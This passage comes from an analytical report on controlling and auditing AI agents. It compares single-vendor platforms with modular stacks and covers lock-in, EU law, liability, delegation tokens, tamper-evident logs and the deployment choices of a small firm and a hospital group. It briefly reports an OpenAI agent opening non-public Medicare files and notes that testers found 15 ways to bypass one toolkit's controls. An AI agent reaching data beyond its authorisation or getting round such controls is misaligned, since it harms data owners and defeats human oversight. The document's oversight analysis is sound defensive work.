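A company that chooses a modular design can also become tied to its gateway. The gateway may accumulate the addresses of dozens of tools, the credentials for reaching them and the sensitivity labels for open sessions. Replacing it then affects almost every agent, even if the gateway uses MCP to connect to both agents and tools. Each Dogwood condition that a company adds to its Cedar rules also makes it harder to leave the supplier that keeps the event history.

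A supplier that supports an open protocol may still limit what customers can connect. SAMexpert observes that Microsoft presents MCP support in Copilot as a programme of selected partners, rather than an open connection for a customer's own tools.

A platform owner may also buy an independent supplier. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, bought Portkey, which made a gateway for AI traffic. Biometric Update's *Identity control plane emerges as next battleground for AI agents* reports that Portkey became the core gateway of Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS platform. Any company that chose Portkey to avoid buying from a platform owner is now a customer of one.

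Agent Security Index lists four more acquisitions among its 16 products:

| Product | Buyer | Date of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Stytch | Twilio | 14 November 2025 |
| Astrix Security | Cisco | 29 June 2026 |
| Oasis Security | Cyera | 3 September 2026 |
| Oso's cloud business | Tiny | 1 October 2026 |

A quarter of the products in the directory therefore changed owner in less than a year, though the directory may not be representative. A new owner can give a small supplier more money and a better chance of survival. But Astrix no longer sells new licences separately, which makes it harder to add to a modular stack. Oasis now operates as Cyera Identity.

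Open-source software offers some protection, because a customer can keep running the existing code after a sale. The customer would have to fix security flaws itself if the new owner stopped publishing updates. Only two of the 16 products, Cerbos and Teleport, are open source or have an open-source edition.

### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) gives European customers some legal help with changing cloud supplier, under rules that took effect on 12 September 2025. DLA Piper (2025) expects the rules to cover most providers of online software, development platforms and computing infrastructure. Exceptions include services that a provider mostly builds for one customer and services it supplies temporarily for testing.

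The provider may demand no more than two months' notice. Article 25, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, then gives the provider at most 30 days to complete the move to another provider or to the customer's own computers. If that is not technically feasible, the provider may take up to seven months. During the move, the provider must give reasonable assistance and the contract stays in force. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switching process itself, including data transfer.

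Whether these rules reach policies and logs depends largely on what counts as "exportable data". Faegre Drinker (2025) describes this as data that the customer's use of the service generates. It excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, and data about the integrity and security of the service. On that definition, the results for an agent platform would probably be:

| Item | Does the customer have a right to it? |
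|---|---|
| Policies that the customer wrote | Probably |
| Records of what its agents did and which calls the platform allowed | Probably, but a provider might claim the security exclusion |
| The event history behind Dogwood rules | Probably, as a record of the customer's own calls |
| The software that evaluates the policies | No, unless the provider has published it |
| The provider's methods for detecting attacks | No |

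The security exclusion is the most likely source of disputes. A log showing that an agent tried to pay a stranger is a security record, but it concerns the customer's security more than the provider's. So the customer would have a strong argument for getting it, though the provider could reasonably remove details that might help someone attack its service.

Customers with a right to their data may still be unable to use it elsewhere. Where no EU interoperability standard applies, Article 30, which Hannes Snellman also reproduces, requires the provider to export the data in a common, machine-readable format, but not to develop new technology or hand over protected software. A customer could therefore receive all its Dogwood rules and event records but have no production engine to run the rules.

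Latham & Watkins think it is unclear how far the Data Act's rules apply to AI that companies sell as an online service. This should matter less for a policy engine, which is ordinary hosted software even if its customers use it to control AI. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act on 19 November 2025, so buyers should check the current wording. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks up the proposed changes in the original text.

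According to Loyens & Loeff, the contract must list every category of data and digital assets that the customer can transfer. Before signing, a company choosing an agent platform should check whether that list includes policies, decision logs and stored approvals.

The Act is less helpful against bundles. Mondaq's guide to the switching rules lists a duty to separate services where technically feasible. But that duty concerns basic infrastructure such as servers and networks, so it probably wouldn't help a customer that wanted E7 at a lower price without Agent 365.

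In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year, and recommended considering special rules for AWS and Microsoft. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether the two companies' cloud services should come under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the conduct of powerful platforms. The Commission aimed to finish in about a year. Both authorities were looking at cloud services in general, but any remedies could also affect agent platforms that run on those clouds.

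### Moving 200 agents

Suppose a company has 200 agents, 30 tools, 150 policies and 1,000 employees who have approved access for the agents. It pays $100 an hour for labour. All the figures in this example are invented.

The company may replace its whole platform, only the policy engine in a modular stack, or every component in the stack. In all three cases, the new policy engine uses a different policy language.

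| Task | Assumption | New platform | New engine in a stack | Whole new stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite policies | 3 hours each | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Create agent identities | 1 hour each | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Reconnect tools | 10 hours each | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Collect approvals | 6 minutes per employee | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Move audit history | One conversion | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Train 10 engineers | 4 hours each for the engine, 16 for everything | 160 | 40 | 160 |
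| Connect and test components | 40 hours per connection | 0 | 40 | 240 |
| Total hours | | 1,310 | 530 | 1,550 |
| Cost | | $131,000 | $53,000 | $155,000 |

If the company only wants a better policy engine, switching costs $78,000 less with the stack than with the platform. Replacing the whole system costs more with the stack, because the company has to connect the new components itself. If the new engine used the old policy language and each policy took half an hour to adapt, every total would fall by $37,500, so a portable policy language would help platform customers as much as stack customers.

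The figures also show how much a supplier could overcharge before a customer would save money by switching. Over three years, the platform's supplier could charge about $3.64 a month more than an equally good rival for each of the 1,000 users. The policy engine's supplier could charge only $1.47 more. But the suppliers of the gateway, identity service and log store could overcharge too, so a stack may split the overcharge among several companies without reducing the total much.

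The stack also needs regular upkeep. If this takes 400 more hours a year than upkeep of a platform, it costs an extra $40,000 a year. The company would have to replace its policy engine about once every two years for the $78,000 saved on each replacement to cover that.

Even this may favour the stack too much, because it assumes that a platform customer would move everything to get a better engine. If the better engine were worth $20,000 a year, or $60,000 over three years, the platform customer would not move. The stack's owner would spend $53,000 on the change, for a net gain of $7,000, but $120,000 in upkeep over the same period would leave it $113,000 worse off. If upkeep took only 100 hours a year, it would cost $30,000 over three years, and a better engine worth about $28,000 a year would cover both the upkeep and the change.

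## Who can be held to account when an agent does harm?

An online shop uses an agent to answer customers and pay refunds. The agent refunds $480 for a coat that the customer never sent back, and the finance manager wants to know who was responsible. If the shop has a modular stack, she may have to ask five suppliers, each of which can blame another. If it has a single-vendor platform, she can ask one company, but that company built and ran the controls and kept the records that would show whether they worked.

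Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat accountability as an arrangement in which someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or a court, that can impose consequences. The forum has to find the right party and get evidence it can trust. Modular designs mainly make the right party harder to find, while platforms mainly make the evidence harder to trust.

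### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers would weaken accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a group that includes Nissenbaum, restate her four barriers. All four could come up in an argument about the coat:

| Barrier | Meaning | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several parties contribute to an outcome, so it is hard to blame any of them | The model, the policy, the gateway and the warehouse's data all played a part |
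| Bugs | Developers treat errors as unavoidable | "Language models sometimes make mistakes" |
| Computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine as if it could answer for itself | "The agent did it" |
| Ownership without liability | Suppliers keep their rights in the software but disclaim responsibility for it | The contract excludes the loss |

Cobbe and colleagues argue that cloud services have raised the first barrier. Software companies used to build other people's components into a finished product. Now each supplier often keeps control of its component and runs it as a service, so several companies take part whenever the product does anything. A company can usually identify its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but not those further up the chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. WorkOS's customers probably encountered it during the feature-flag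 outage of October 2025.

The companies involved can also change from one use to the next, which seems especially likely with agents because the model chooses the tools. One refund might involve a translation service and a fraud check, and the next neither. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about who supplies whom.

Sometimes no supplier has made a mistake. Suppose the warehouse's system marks a coat as "returned" when the customer prints a postage label, while the shop's policy takes "returned" to mean that the coat has arrived. Both systems work as designed, but together they refund a customer who still has the coat. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a risk may not appear until someone uses the combined system. It argues for dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge,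 control and ability to prevent the harm. The warehouse knew what its "returned" status meant, but the shop wrote the policy and could have asked for proof of arrival, so it would probably bear most of the responsibility. The gateway's supplier only passed on a message that it had no way to interpret.

A platform reduces the number of companies involved, but several remain. The shop still writes the policy, and the warehouse and the payment company are separate businesses. Even the model may come from another company, since Amazon and Microsoft both sell access to other companies' models.

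### The records behind one refund

To find the cause, the finance manager needs seven records. In this example, outside suppliers host all the components:

| Record | Question it answers | Holder with a modular stack | Holder with a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's message and the agent's steps | What was the agent trying to do? | Supplier of the agent's runtime | Platform |
| The grant of authority | Which employee let the agent pay refunds, and up to what amount? | Supplier of the authorisation server | Platform |
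| The policy in force that day | What did the rule permit? | Supplier of the policy engine, and the shop if it kept a copy | Platform, and the shop if it kept a copy |
| The decision and the facts behind it | Why did the engine allow the refund? | Supplier of the policy engine | Platform |
| The call that went to the payment company | Did it match what the engine had approved? | Supplier of the gateway | Platform |
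| The return status | Had the coat arrived? | Warehouse | Warehouse |
| The payment | Who received the $480? | Payment company | Payment company |

Who is at fault depends on what happened. If the engine denied the refund and the gateway sent it anyway, the gateway's supplier is at fault. If a supervisor approved the refund by hand, the shop is at fault. If the model made up the return status and the policy accepted it, the shop is mostly at fault, because it wrote a policy that relied on the model to report the status. Here the finance manager has to compare the engine's record, which shows that it received the status "returned", with the warehouse's record, which shows that this meant a label had been printed.

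In a modular stack, the audit trail can break at any handover. The token may identify the agent but not the employee who authorised it. The gateway and the engine may number their records differently, and the suppliers may delete records at different times. If the shop discovers the missing coat at a stocktake 75 days later and the engine's supplier keeps records of its decisions for only 30 days, nobody can establish which status the engine received.

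With a platform, the first five records are in one place and probably share an identifier. The trail can still break where it leaves the platform for the warehouse or the payment company. It can also break inside the platform, if the platform was at fault. For example, if its engine misread a correct policy, the customer's log would show an ordinary "allow", and the evidence of the fault would be in internal logs that only the platform's engineers can read.

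### Linking the refund to a person

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so it has some interest in a low figure. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that have a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls with no credential, because they look legitimate.

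A false link can be worse than a missing one. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that there is a single handover from one program to one service. Developers who use it unchanged for agents may let the agent reuse an employee's token. The payment company's log would then wrongly show that the employee refunded the coat herself.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to record both the person and the agent. A support manager at the shop would have an ordinary ID token from her login. The agent would have its own ID token, which could also describe its limitations. The manager would then sign a third, the delegation token, containing fingerprints of the other two, the actions she permits and an expiry date. The payment company could check that this agent was acting for this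 manager, and that she had allowed refunds of up to, say, $500. The delegation token could also include an address where the payment company can log what the agent did.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that someone with the manager's key signed the delegation and proving that she intended a particular result. The cryptographic signature can prove the first, but it can't show that she meant to refund this coat, because a language model made the choices between her general permission and the payment. To get evidence of her intent, the shop could ask her to approve each large refund, though she might approve them without reading them.

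The scheme also creates a privacy risk, because an identity provider that handles every login can follow a person's agents from one service to another. South and colleagues describe this as a potential single point of surveillance. They suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative, which are signed statements that the agent can present without involving the provider each time. However, there are fewer ready-made tools for renewing and cancelling these credentials.

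Since South and colleagues published their design in January 2025, most further work has been proposals and prototypes. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) defines standard fields for an agent's identity, for evidence that its software is intact and for its delegation chain. It is one author's proposal, although its subtitle calls it a "standard extension". Surapani and colleagues describe the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which records a person's approval at the start of a session. Each agent that passes on the work adds a signed entry, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain without contacting the issuer.

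*AI Identity* found in April 2026 that there was still no production-ready standard that let every service in a series of agents trace authority back to the original person. Keycloak has since added support for ID-JAG, which helps carry a user's identity from one company to another, but each grant covers only one handover. A shop could therefore have good evidence that its manager authorised its own agent, but much weaker evidence if that agent passed the refund to another company's agent.

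### Hash chains and independent copies

The finance manager also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different fingerprint. If rₙ is the latest record and hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, the new fingerprint is:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone changes the $480 refund in record 41 to $48. The fingerprint of record 41 will no longer match the one that went into record 42, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

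Whoever controls an entire hash-chained log can alter a record and recalculate every fingerprint from that record onwards, producing a new chain that looks valid. A hash chain therefore protects against an intruder who can edit a few records, but not against the company that keeps the log. This is a serious limitation on a platform, where that company may be the one under investigation.

The shop can fix this by regularly saving the latest fingerprint somewhere the supplier can't change, such as with its accountants. With the widely used SHA-256 function, a fingerprint is only 32 bytes long, and nobody can read customers' details from it. If the supplier later presents a rewritten log, its fingerprints won't match the one the accountants hold, so the shop can tell that the log was changed. To restore the original record, the shop needs a full copy of the log, which it has to protect like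 any other store of customer data.

The signature on each decision record in Tallam's design shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but a faulty engine can sign a false record. Signatures and hash chains also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. The best check for missing events is a record from a company with different interests. If the payment company lists 1,204 refunds in a month and the platform's log contains only 1,203 approvals, the agent made one refund without an approval.

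All of this works with either design, as long as the supplier lets the shop copy its logs. The shop has to start copying before anything goes wrong, because a copy made after a dispute begins is only as reliable as the log it came from.

### Matching records from different companies

A trace identifier can link the shop's own records, but the payment company may file the refund under its own reference number. Unless the gateway stored both identifiers, the finance manager has to match the records by amount and time. That could work for a $480 coat, but it would be unreliable if the agent pays thirty $20 refunds an hour, especially if the two companies' clocks differ.

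PROV-DM, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from, includes a relation called `actedOnBehalfOf`. It could link a payment agent to the support agent that called it, and the support agent to the manager. Following these links reconstructs the delegation chain, as long as every company records its part. Surapani and colleagues find that current attribution and audit methods work fairly well inside one organisation but fail across organisations, because they assume that one party keeps all the records.

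Tallam accepts that investigators will often have only some of the records. Each record should therefore identify the ones before and after it, so that investigators can notice a gap. Without those references, a shop that cannot find a supervisor's approval for a refund would not know whether to blame its agent for acting without approval or its record-keeping for losing the approval.

Among other questions, Booth and colleagues asked the public in February 2026 about two of these problems: how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable, and how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation.

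### Exchange Online and the Medicare files

In May and June 2023, intruders linked to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login tokens. In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported that the intrusion had affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a more expensive licence that logged an event each time someone opened a message. Its security team had written an alert for unusual patterns in those events. Customers on cheaper licences did not get these events. Sending their logs to an independent store would not have helped, because the store can copy only what the supplier provides. After the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to include more types of log at no extra charge.

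Outsiders also had to rely on Microsoft to explain how the intruders got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a program saves when it fails. The Board found that Microsoft did not know how the theft happened and did not correct its published account until March 2024. The case involved mail rather than agents, but it is good evidence of what can go wrong when one company runs a system and decides which records its customers get.

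In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, between 72 and 101 days later. The government's access logs might have shown that a program had fetched the files. OpenAI's records would normally contain the agent's instructions and earlier steps, which would help explain why it fetched them. If the server holding the files had kept access logs for only 60 days, the logs of the incident would have been gone before the government was told.

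A modular stack would not necessarily have led to earlier disclosure. The victim of the intrusion had not chosen the agent's supplier and had no contract covering the agent's logs. In such cases, a legal duty to keep records and report incidents is probably more useful than any choice of architecture.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes duties of this kind on "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Five articles are especially relevant to the records and controls of an agent:

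| Article | Main duty | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the automatic logs under its control, usually for at least six months | Provider |
| 25 | Agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs from its component suppliers | Provider and suppliers |
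| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and report serious incidents | Deployer |

Under Article 25, a company can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

Probably none of these duties would apply to the shop's refund agent, because the Act does not list ordinary retail refunds as a high-risk use. An agent that helps a public authority decide whether to reclaim someone's welfare benefits would be much more likely to count as high-risk. Even then, as Surapani and colleagues note, the Act exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work and do not materially influence the decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

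An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), gives both dates.

Surapani and colleagues stress that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability and human oversight, not an architecture. An authority could meet Article 12 with a platform's log or with five suppliers' logs that share an identifier. Hash chains and signed delegation tokens may help show compliance, but the Act doesn't require them.

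The words "under its control" could leave a gap in the logging duties for either design. Articles 19 and 26 don't seem to require the supplier of a policy engine to keep logs if it is neither the provider nor the deployer. The provider would have to secure those logs through the written agreement in Article 25. That article exempts most tools and components published under a free and open-source licence, although a company that runs such a component itself would hold the logs anyway.

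Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act in 2023 for a related problem. A company that used a general AI service for a high-risk purpose would become responsible for how someone else had built it, even though the company could neither inspect nor change the service. The final Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate and share the necessary information. But a provider can avoid that duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A small customer would then be responsible for the system without having the information it needs.

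### What suppliers promise to pay

A customer with a complaint can usually go to the company that deployed the agent. South and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, whose website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. By that reasoning, a shop whose agent wrongly refuses a refund can't send the customer to the supplier of its policy engine, whichever design it has chosen.

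The shop might also have to honour a refund that its agent had no permission to offer. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business can be bound by what its representative does if an outsider reasonably believes the representative has permission. South and colleagues think it is uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents. A delegation token with a visible limit would help the shop, because another company's software could check the limit before relying on the agent's promise.

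Recovering the money from a supplier is harder. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers of AI services commonly disclaim responsibility for what happens through their use, and offer smaller customers a standard contract. AWS's standard customer agreement and the Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Open Policy Agent, show how little the two designs differ here:

| Term | AWS | Open Policy Agent |
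|---|---|---|
| Promise that the software works correctly | Very limited | None |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded |
| Most the customer can usually recover | What it paid for the service at fault in the previous 12 months | Nothing, unless the law requires it or someone has agreed to it in writing |

Suppose a fault in the policy engine leads a shop's agent to pay 1,000 wrong refunds of $480 each, a loss of $480,000. If the shop paid AWS $12,000 for the policy service that year, it could recover at most that amount, or 2.5% of the loss. With Open Policy Agent, which is free, it would probably recover nothing. It might recover more if it had bought a supported version from a company that accepts some liability in its contract.

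Buying more from one platform doesn't necessarily raise the limit, because AWS bases it on the fees for the service that caused the loss. If the shop spent $200,000 a year with AWS but only $12,000 of it on the policy service, the limit would still be $12,000. To recover even that much, the shop would have to show that the engine, not its own policy, was at fault. On a platform, much of the evidence for that would come from AWS.

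Contracts don't settle every question of responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI providers typically describe themselves as "processors" of personal data. EU law gives processors fewer duties than "controllers", who decide how and why to use the data. The EU's highest court looks at what a company does, whatever its contract calls it. A platform that used the shop's refund conversations to improve its own models could therefore be a controller for that use, but someone would have to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

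## Which layers can be bundled and which kept separate?

A mixed design takes some layers from one platform and keeps others replaceable. For example, the shop that refunded the coat could buy its gateway and policy engine from AWS and still copy the logs to its own log store. Most companies with more than a few agents probably end up with a mixed design, because they already have an employee directory, a log store and a cloud provider before they buy anything for agents. These designs tend to follow one of three patterns.

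### A bundled runtime with a portable policy format

The Agent Governance Toolkit is Microsoft's open-source software for controlling agents. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes seven packages that developers can install separately, including a policy engine, an agent identity system and a runtime with an emergency stop. A team can start with the policy engine and add identities once its agents begin to work together. Microsoft says the core packages don't need its cloud.

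AGT bundles these layers but makes its policy format portable. Version 5.0 adopts the Agent Control Specification (ACS), and AGT's adapters for agent frameworks carry out the ACS verdicts. A company that left AGT could in principle keep its manifest and rules and replace only the identities, sandboxing and audit.

The engine in Microsoft's AGT originally accepted only its own rules, and developers later connected Open Policy Agent and Cedar in two incompatible ways. Microsoft's *ADR 0015* (2026) explains that nobody could write code that worked with both engines, or add a third without first studying the existing connections. In May 2026, the project decided to put all the engines behind one interface.

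The portable format already has two versions. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists five differences between AGT's copy and the original. For example, AGT's copy adds a section for configuring human approvals and handles redaction differently. A company that used these features would have to edit its manifest before moving to a runtime that follows the original.

Other companies are connecting their products to AGT. Geordie, which sells controls for agents, says its customers can import and export policies in ACS formats. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a connection to a framework from outside Microsoft, with a "steer" verdict that gives the agent guidance instead of blocking it. ACS has no directly equivalent verdict.

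AGT is also immature. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, recommends a limited trial on one non-critical agent. Rubinlake found no documented production use and reports that outside testers published 15 ways to bypass the controls. Version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five, so the boundaries between its parts are still changing. Microsoft wants to hand the project to a foundation but, according to Rubinlake, has not yet done so.

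### One control layer over several platforms

A company can instead leave its agents on several platforms and buy a separate product to manage them all. Biometric Update's *Okta pushes vendor-neutral identity governance for AI agents* describes one such product, Okta for AI Agents. An administrator imports agents from Amazon's AgentCore into Okta's registry, assigns each one a human owner and specifies which resources it may access. Okta records tool calls and authorisation decisions, and can send these records to the company's own monitoring system. The product also accepts identity providers other than Okta.

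Okta calls this "the neutral platform". It is neutral between cloud providers, in that a customer can manage Amazon's and Salesforce's agents in the same place. But Okta wants to supply the management layer itself, and a company that keeps its list of owners, access rules and approvals in Okta would have to move all of them if it left.

The off switch needs testing too. Okta offers a way to deactivate an agent with a single action, but an AgentCore agent runs on Amazon's computers. If deactivation only prevents Okta from issuing new tokens, an agent with a one-hour token could keep working for up to an hour. A buyer can check this by deactivating a test agent halfway through a task.

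WSO2 Agent Manager is an open-source product of the same kind. It can run agents itself or apply central policies to agents that run elsewhere. Techzine's *WSO2 defines identity, governance & scale for AI agents* reports WSO2's claim that open standards and an Apache 2.0 licence prevent lock-in. The licence partly supports this claim, but customers who left the product would still have to move their policies and agent records. Techzine also questions how much is new in such a crowded market.

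Adding a control layer also makes conflicting decisions possible. Gayton (2026), in *AI agent governance takes shape at Okta's Oktane event*, quotes the analyst Krista Case, who wonders which platform will have final authority when several disagree about an action. A company could adopt Cedar's rule that any denial wins, which is safer but blocks more legitimate work. If two layers each wrongly deny 2% of legitimate calls, and their mistakes are independent, together they deny about 4%.

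### One internal authority that accepts outside identities

DataRobot's *Govern natively, federate outward, and what breaks across trust domains* starts from the observation that a large company will never get everyone onto one identity provider. It may have a directory for employees, another system for its programs, a third in one department's cloud account and several more from acquisitions. DataRobot recommends governing agents from one internal authorisation server, which accepts identities from all these systems. Engineers call this federation. An agent on Google Cloud might use it as follows:

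1. The agent presents its Google credential to the company's authorisation server.
2. The server verifies the credential and looks up the agent's permissions in the company's own records.
3. The server issues a short-lived token that expresses those permissions in the company's own terms.
4. The agent calls an internal service with this token, and a separate policy engine decides whether to allow the call.

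The internal service doesn't have to interpret Google's permissions, so the company could move the agent to another cloud without changing the service. The authorisation server is much harder to replace, because every agent and service depends on it.

DataRobot, which sells software for running agents, acknowledges that this works only inside one trust domain. A company can control what a supplier's agent does in the company's own systems, because it issues the tokens that those systems accept. It lacks this control when its own agent calls the supplier's systems, which may not accept its tokens.

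### When integration beats modularity

Economists and management researchers have studied the same choice in other industries. In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark used the history of the computer industry to explain the value of modular designs. A customer with separate components can keep each improvement and reject each failure, instead of having to accept or reject them all together.

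Suppose suppliers offer new versions of five components, and each is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than the current one. A customer who can choose each component separately gains an average of half a point per component, or 2.5 points in total. A customer who must take all five or none gains 0.94 points on average, because the worse components cancel much of the improvement. If the gains follow a bell curve instead, splitting a product into *n* equal, independent parts multiplies the expected gain by √*n*.

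This advantage has to outweigh the work of connecting and testing the parts. It also depends on the parts being independent. If a new policy engine works well only with its maker's gateway, the customer can't choose the best of each. Baldwin and Clark point out that designers have to understand such dependencies before they can write good interface rules. Otherwise, problems appear only when someone puts the parts together.

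Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor, in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), argue that integrated suppliers have the advantage while products are not yet good enough, because their engineers can change every part at once. Once products are good enough, customers care more about price and flexibility, and modular suppliers gain. Christensen and Raynor say an interface between companies works only if both sides can specify what matters, measure whether they got it and predict how the parts will affect each other.

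The main objection to the theory is that it explains past changes better than it predicts new ones, because nobody can say beforehand when a product will be good enough. Christensen doubted in 2007 that the iPhone would succeed, yet Apple's integrated design continued to sell well long after phones met most people's basic needs. Interfaces can also become unsettled again. In a 2008 study of the bicycle industry, Sebastian Fixson and Jin-Kyu Park described how Shimano took over a market of interchangeable parts by selling gears, shifters and chains that worked best as a set.

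Buyers also can't easily tell which attacks a security control has missed, whereas they can tell when a phone is slow. Companies may therefore decide too early that agent controls are good enough, and separate them before anyone understands how they depend on each other.

### Which interfaces have settled?

Surapani and colleagues call the standards for agent authorisation "pre-convergent", because no combination of them covers the whole stack. They find the most progress in identity and delegation. Enforcement is among the least standardised areas, because no standard specifies where the checks must go. Applying Christensen and Raynor's conditions to each layer suggests the following choices:

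| Layer | Settled | Unsettled | Sensible choice for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | How a program proves which program it is | How to describe an agent and its owner to every platform | Bundle, but use standard credentials |
| Delegation | How to request and exchange tokens | What the permissions mean, and how to prove attenuation | Bundle within one company |
| Decision on one call | How to send the question and the answer | The policy language | Keep replaceable |
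| Enforcement | How a gateway receives an MCP call | Where the checks belong inside an agent's framework | Bundle with the runtime |
| Session history | Very little | How to share labels and earlier events | Bundle with enforcement |
| Audit | How to format and link records | How to prove that records are true and complete | Keep a separate copy |

The policy decision is the best candidate for separation, because a buyer can specify the question, check the answer and replay old questions to a new engine. Session history is the worst candidate, because the gateway, the framework and the policy engine all need it, and an error in one affects the others in ways that are hard to predict.

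Audit may become easier to separate. SC Media's *Linux Foundation to govern TRACE specification for AI agent security* describes TRACE, a format for evidence that the computer's hardware helps to produce. A TRACE record links the software that ran to the policies it applied and the tools it called. A customer could use the record to check some of a supplier's claims without access to the supplier's computers. The specification is new. Its software library was downloaded about 135,000 times in ten weeks, which is better evidence of interest than of reliable use.

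### A 40-person firm on one cloud

How much of this a company needs depends on its agents. Surapani and colleagues distinguish minimal from complex deployments. A minimal deployment has a single agent with preconfigured tools and no sub-agents, working inside one organisation. Identity and enforcement are essential, and audit is important for compliance. The other requirements, such as attenuation, are less urgent because the delegation chain is short. All seven requirements are critical in a complex deployment, which spans several organisations and has agents that delegate work and find new tools as they go.

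A 40-person engineering firm might run three agents on AWS. One answers questions about office procedures, another files invoices and the third prepares payments. None passes work to another, so this is close to a minimal deployment.

| Layer | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Bundle agent identities, but keep the existing employee directory | The firm has no second cloud to connect |
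| Delegation | Bundle | No agent delegates to another |
| Decision | Bundle, but save every Cedar policy outside AWS | The text is the most portable part |
| Enforcement and session history | Bundle | AgentCore already connects them |
| Audit | Bundle, but copy the logs elsewhere every week | The firm may need evidence against AWS |
| Large payments | Keep a separate limit at the bank | It still works if the agent's controls fail |

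The firm may have only one person looking after its computers. Even 100 hours a year maintaining a modular stack would take two and a half of that person's working weeks. Surapani and colleagues also warn that developers avoid controls that make their work harder, so a platform's ready-made check could protect the firm more than a better one that is never fully installed.

The bank's limit is the most valuable separate component, and it costs almost nothing. If the bank requires a director to approve every payment above $2,000, a wrong verdict from AWS can't by itself cause a $20,000 payment. The director has to check the payment against the invoice, or the second check will repeat the first one's mistake.

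The three agents don't need equally strict rules. DataRobot recommends scaling controls to the damage an agent could do. The procedures agent could therefore have read access to the whole staff handbook, while the payment agent would get a new, narrow permission for each task. The firm should reconsider its delegation layer if the payment agent starts handing work to another company's agent.

### A hospital group with three clouds

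A hospital group might keep patient records on Azure, store scans on Google Cloud and run its billing on AWS. Outside suppliers might run agents that book appointments and prepare insurance claims. Nobody can put all of this on one platform, because the suppliers choose their own.

| Layer | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Let each cloud and supplier issue its own | The group can't make them all move |
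| Delegation | Run one authorisation server for the group | The group decides what its permissions mean |
| Decision | Use a separate, replaceable policy engine | The same patient-data rules apply on every cloud |
| Enforcement inside each cloud | Bundle with that cloud's gateway | It is closest to the tools there |
| Enforcement in front of patient records | Run one gateway for the group | Suppliers' agents may bypass the cloud gateways |
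| Session history | Bundle with the patient-records gateway | The history and the check must stay together |
| Audit | Keep a store of the group's own | No supplier has the whole history |

The authorisation server cuts the number of permission translations the group needs from a possible 36 to 12. Without it, the group might have to interpret each of its 12 suppliers' permissions separately on each of three clouds. With it, the booking agent presents its supplier's credential and receives a token that lets it, say, read free appointments at one clinic until six o'clock.

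The group also has to check whether each cloud's gateway can query an outside policy engine. If a gateway can't, the group would have to keep a translated copy of its rules on that cloud, and the copies could become inconsistent.

If the authorisation server failed, every agent in the group would stop. The group should run a spare, but it also needs a way to treat patients if both fail. Agents should fail closed, and doctors and nurses should open records through a login that doesn't depend on the same server. Staff would book appointments by hand for a few hours, which is inconvenient but safer than letting unchecked agents into patient records.

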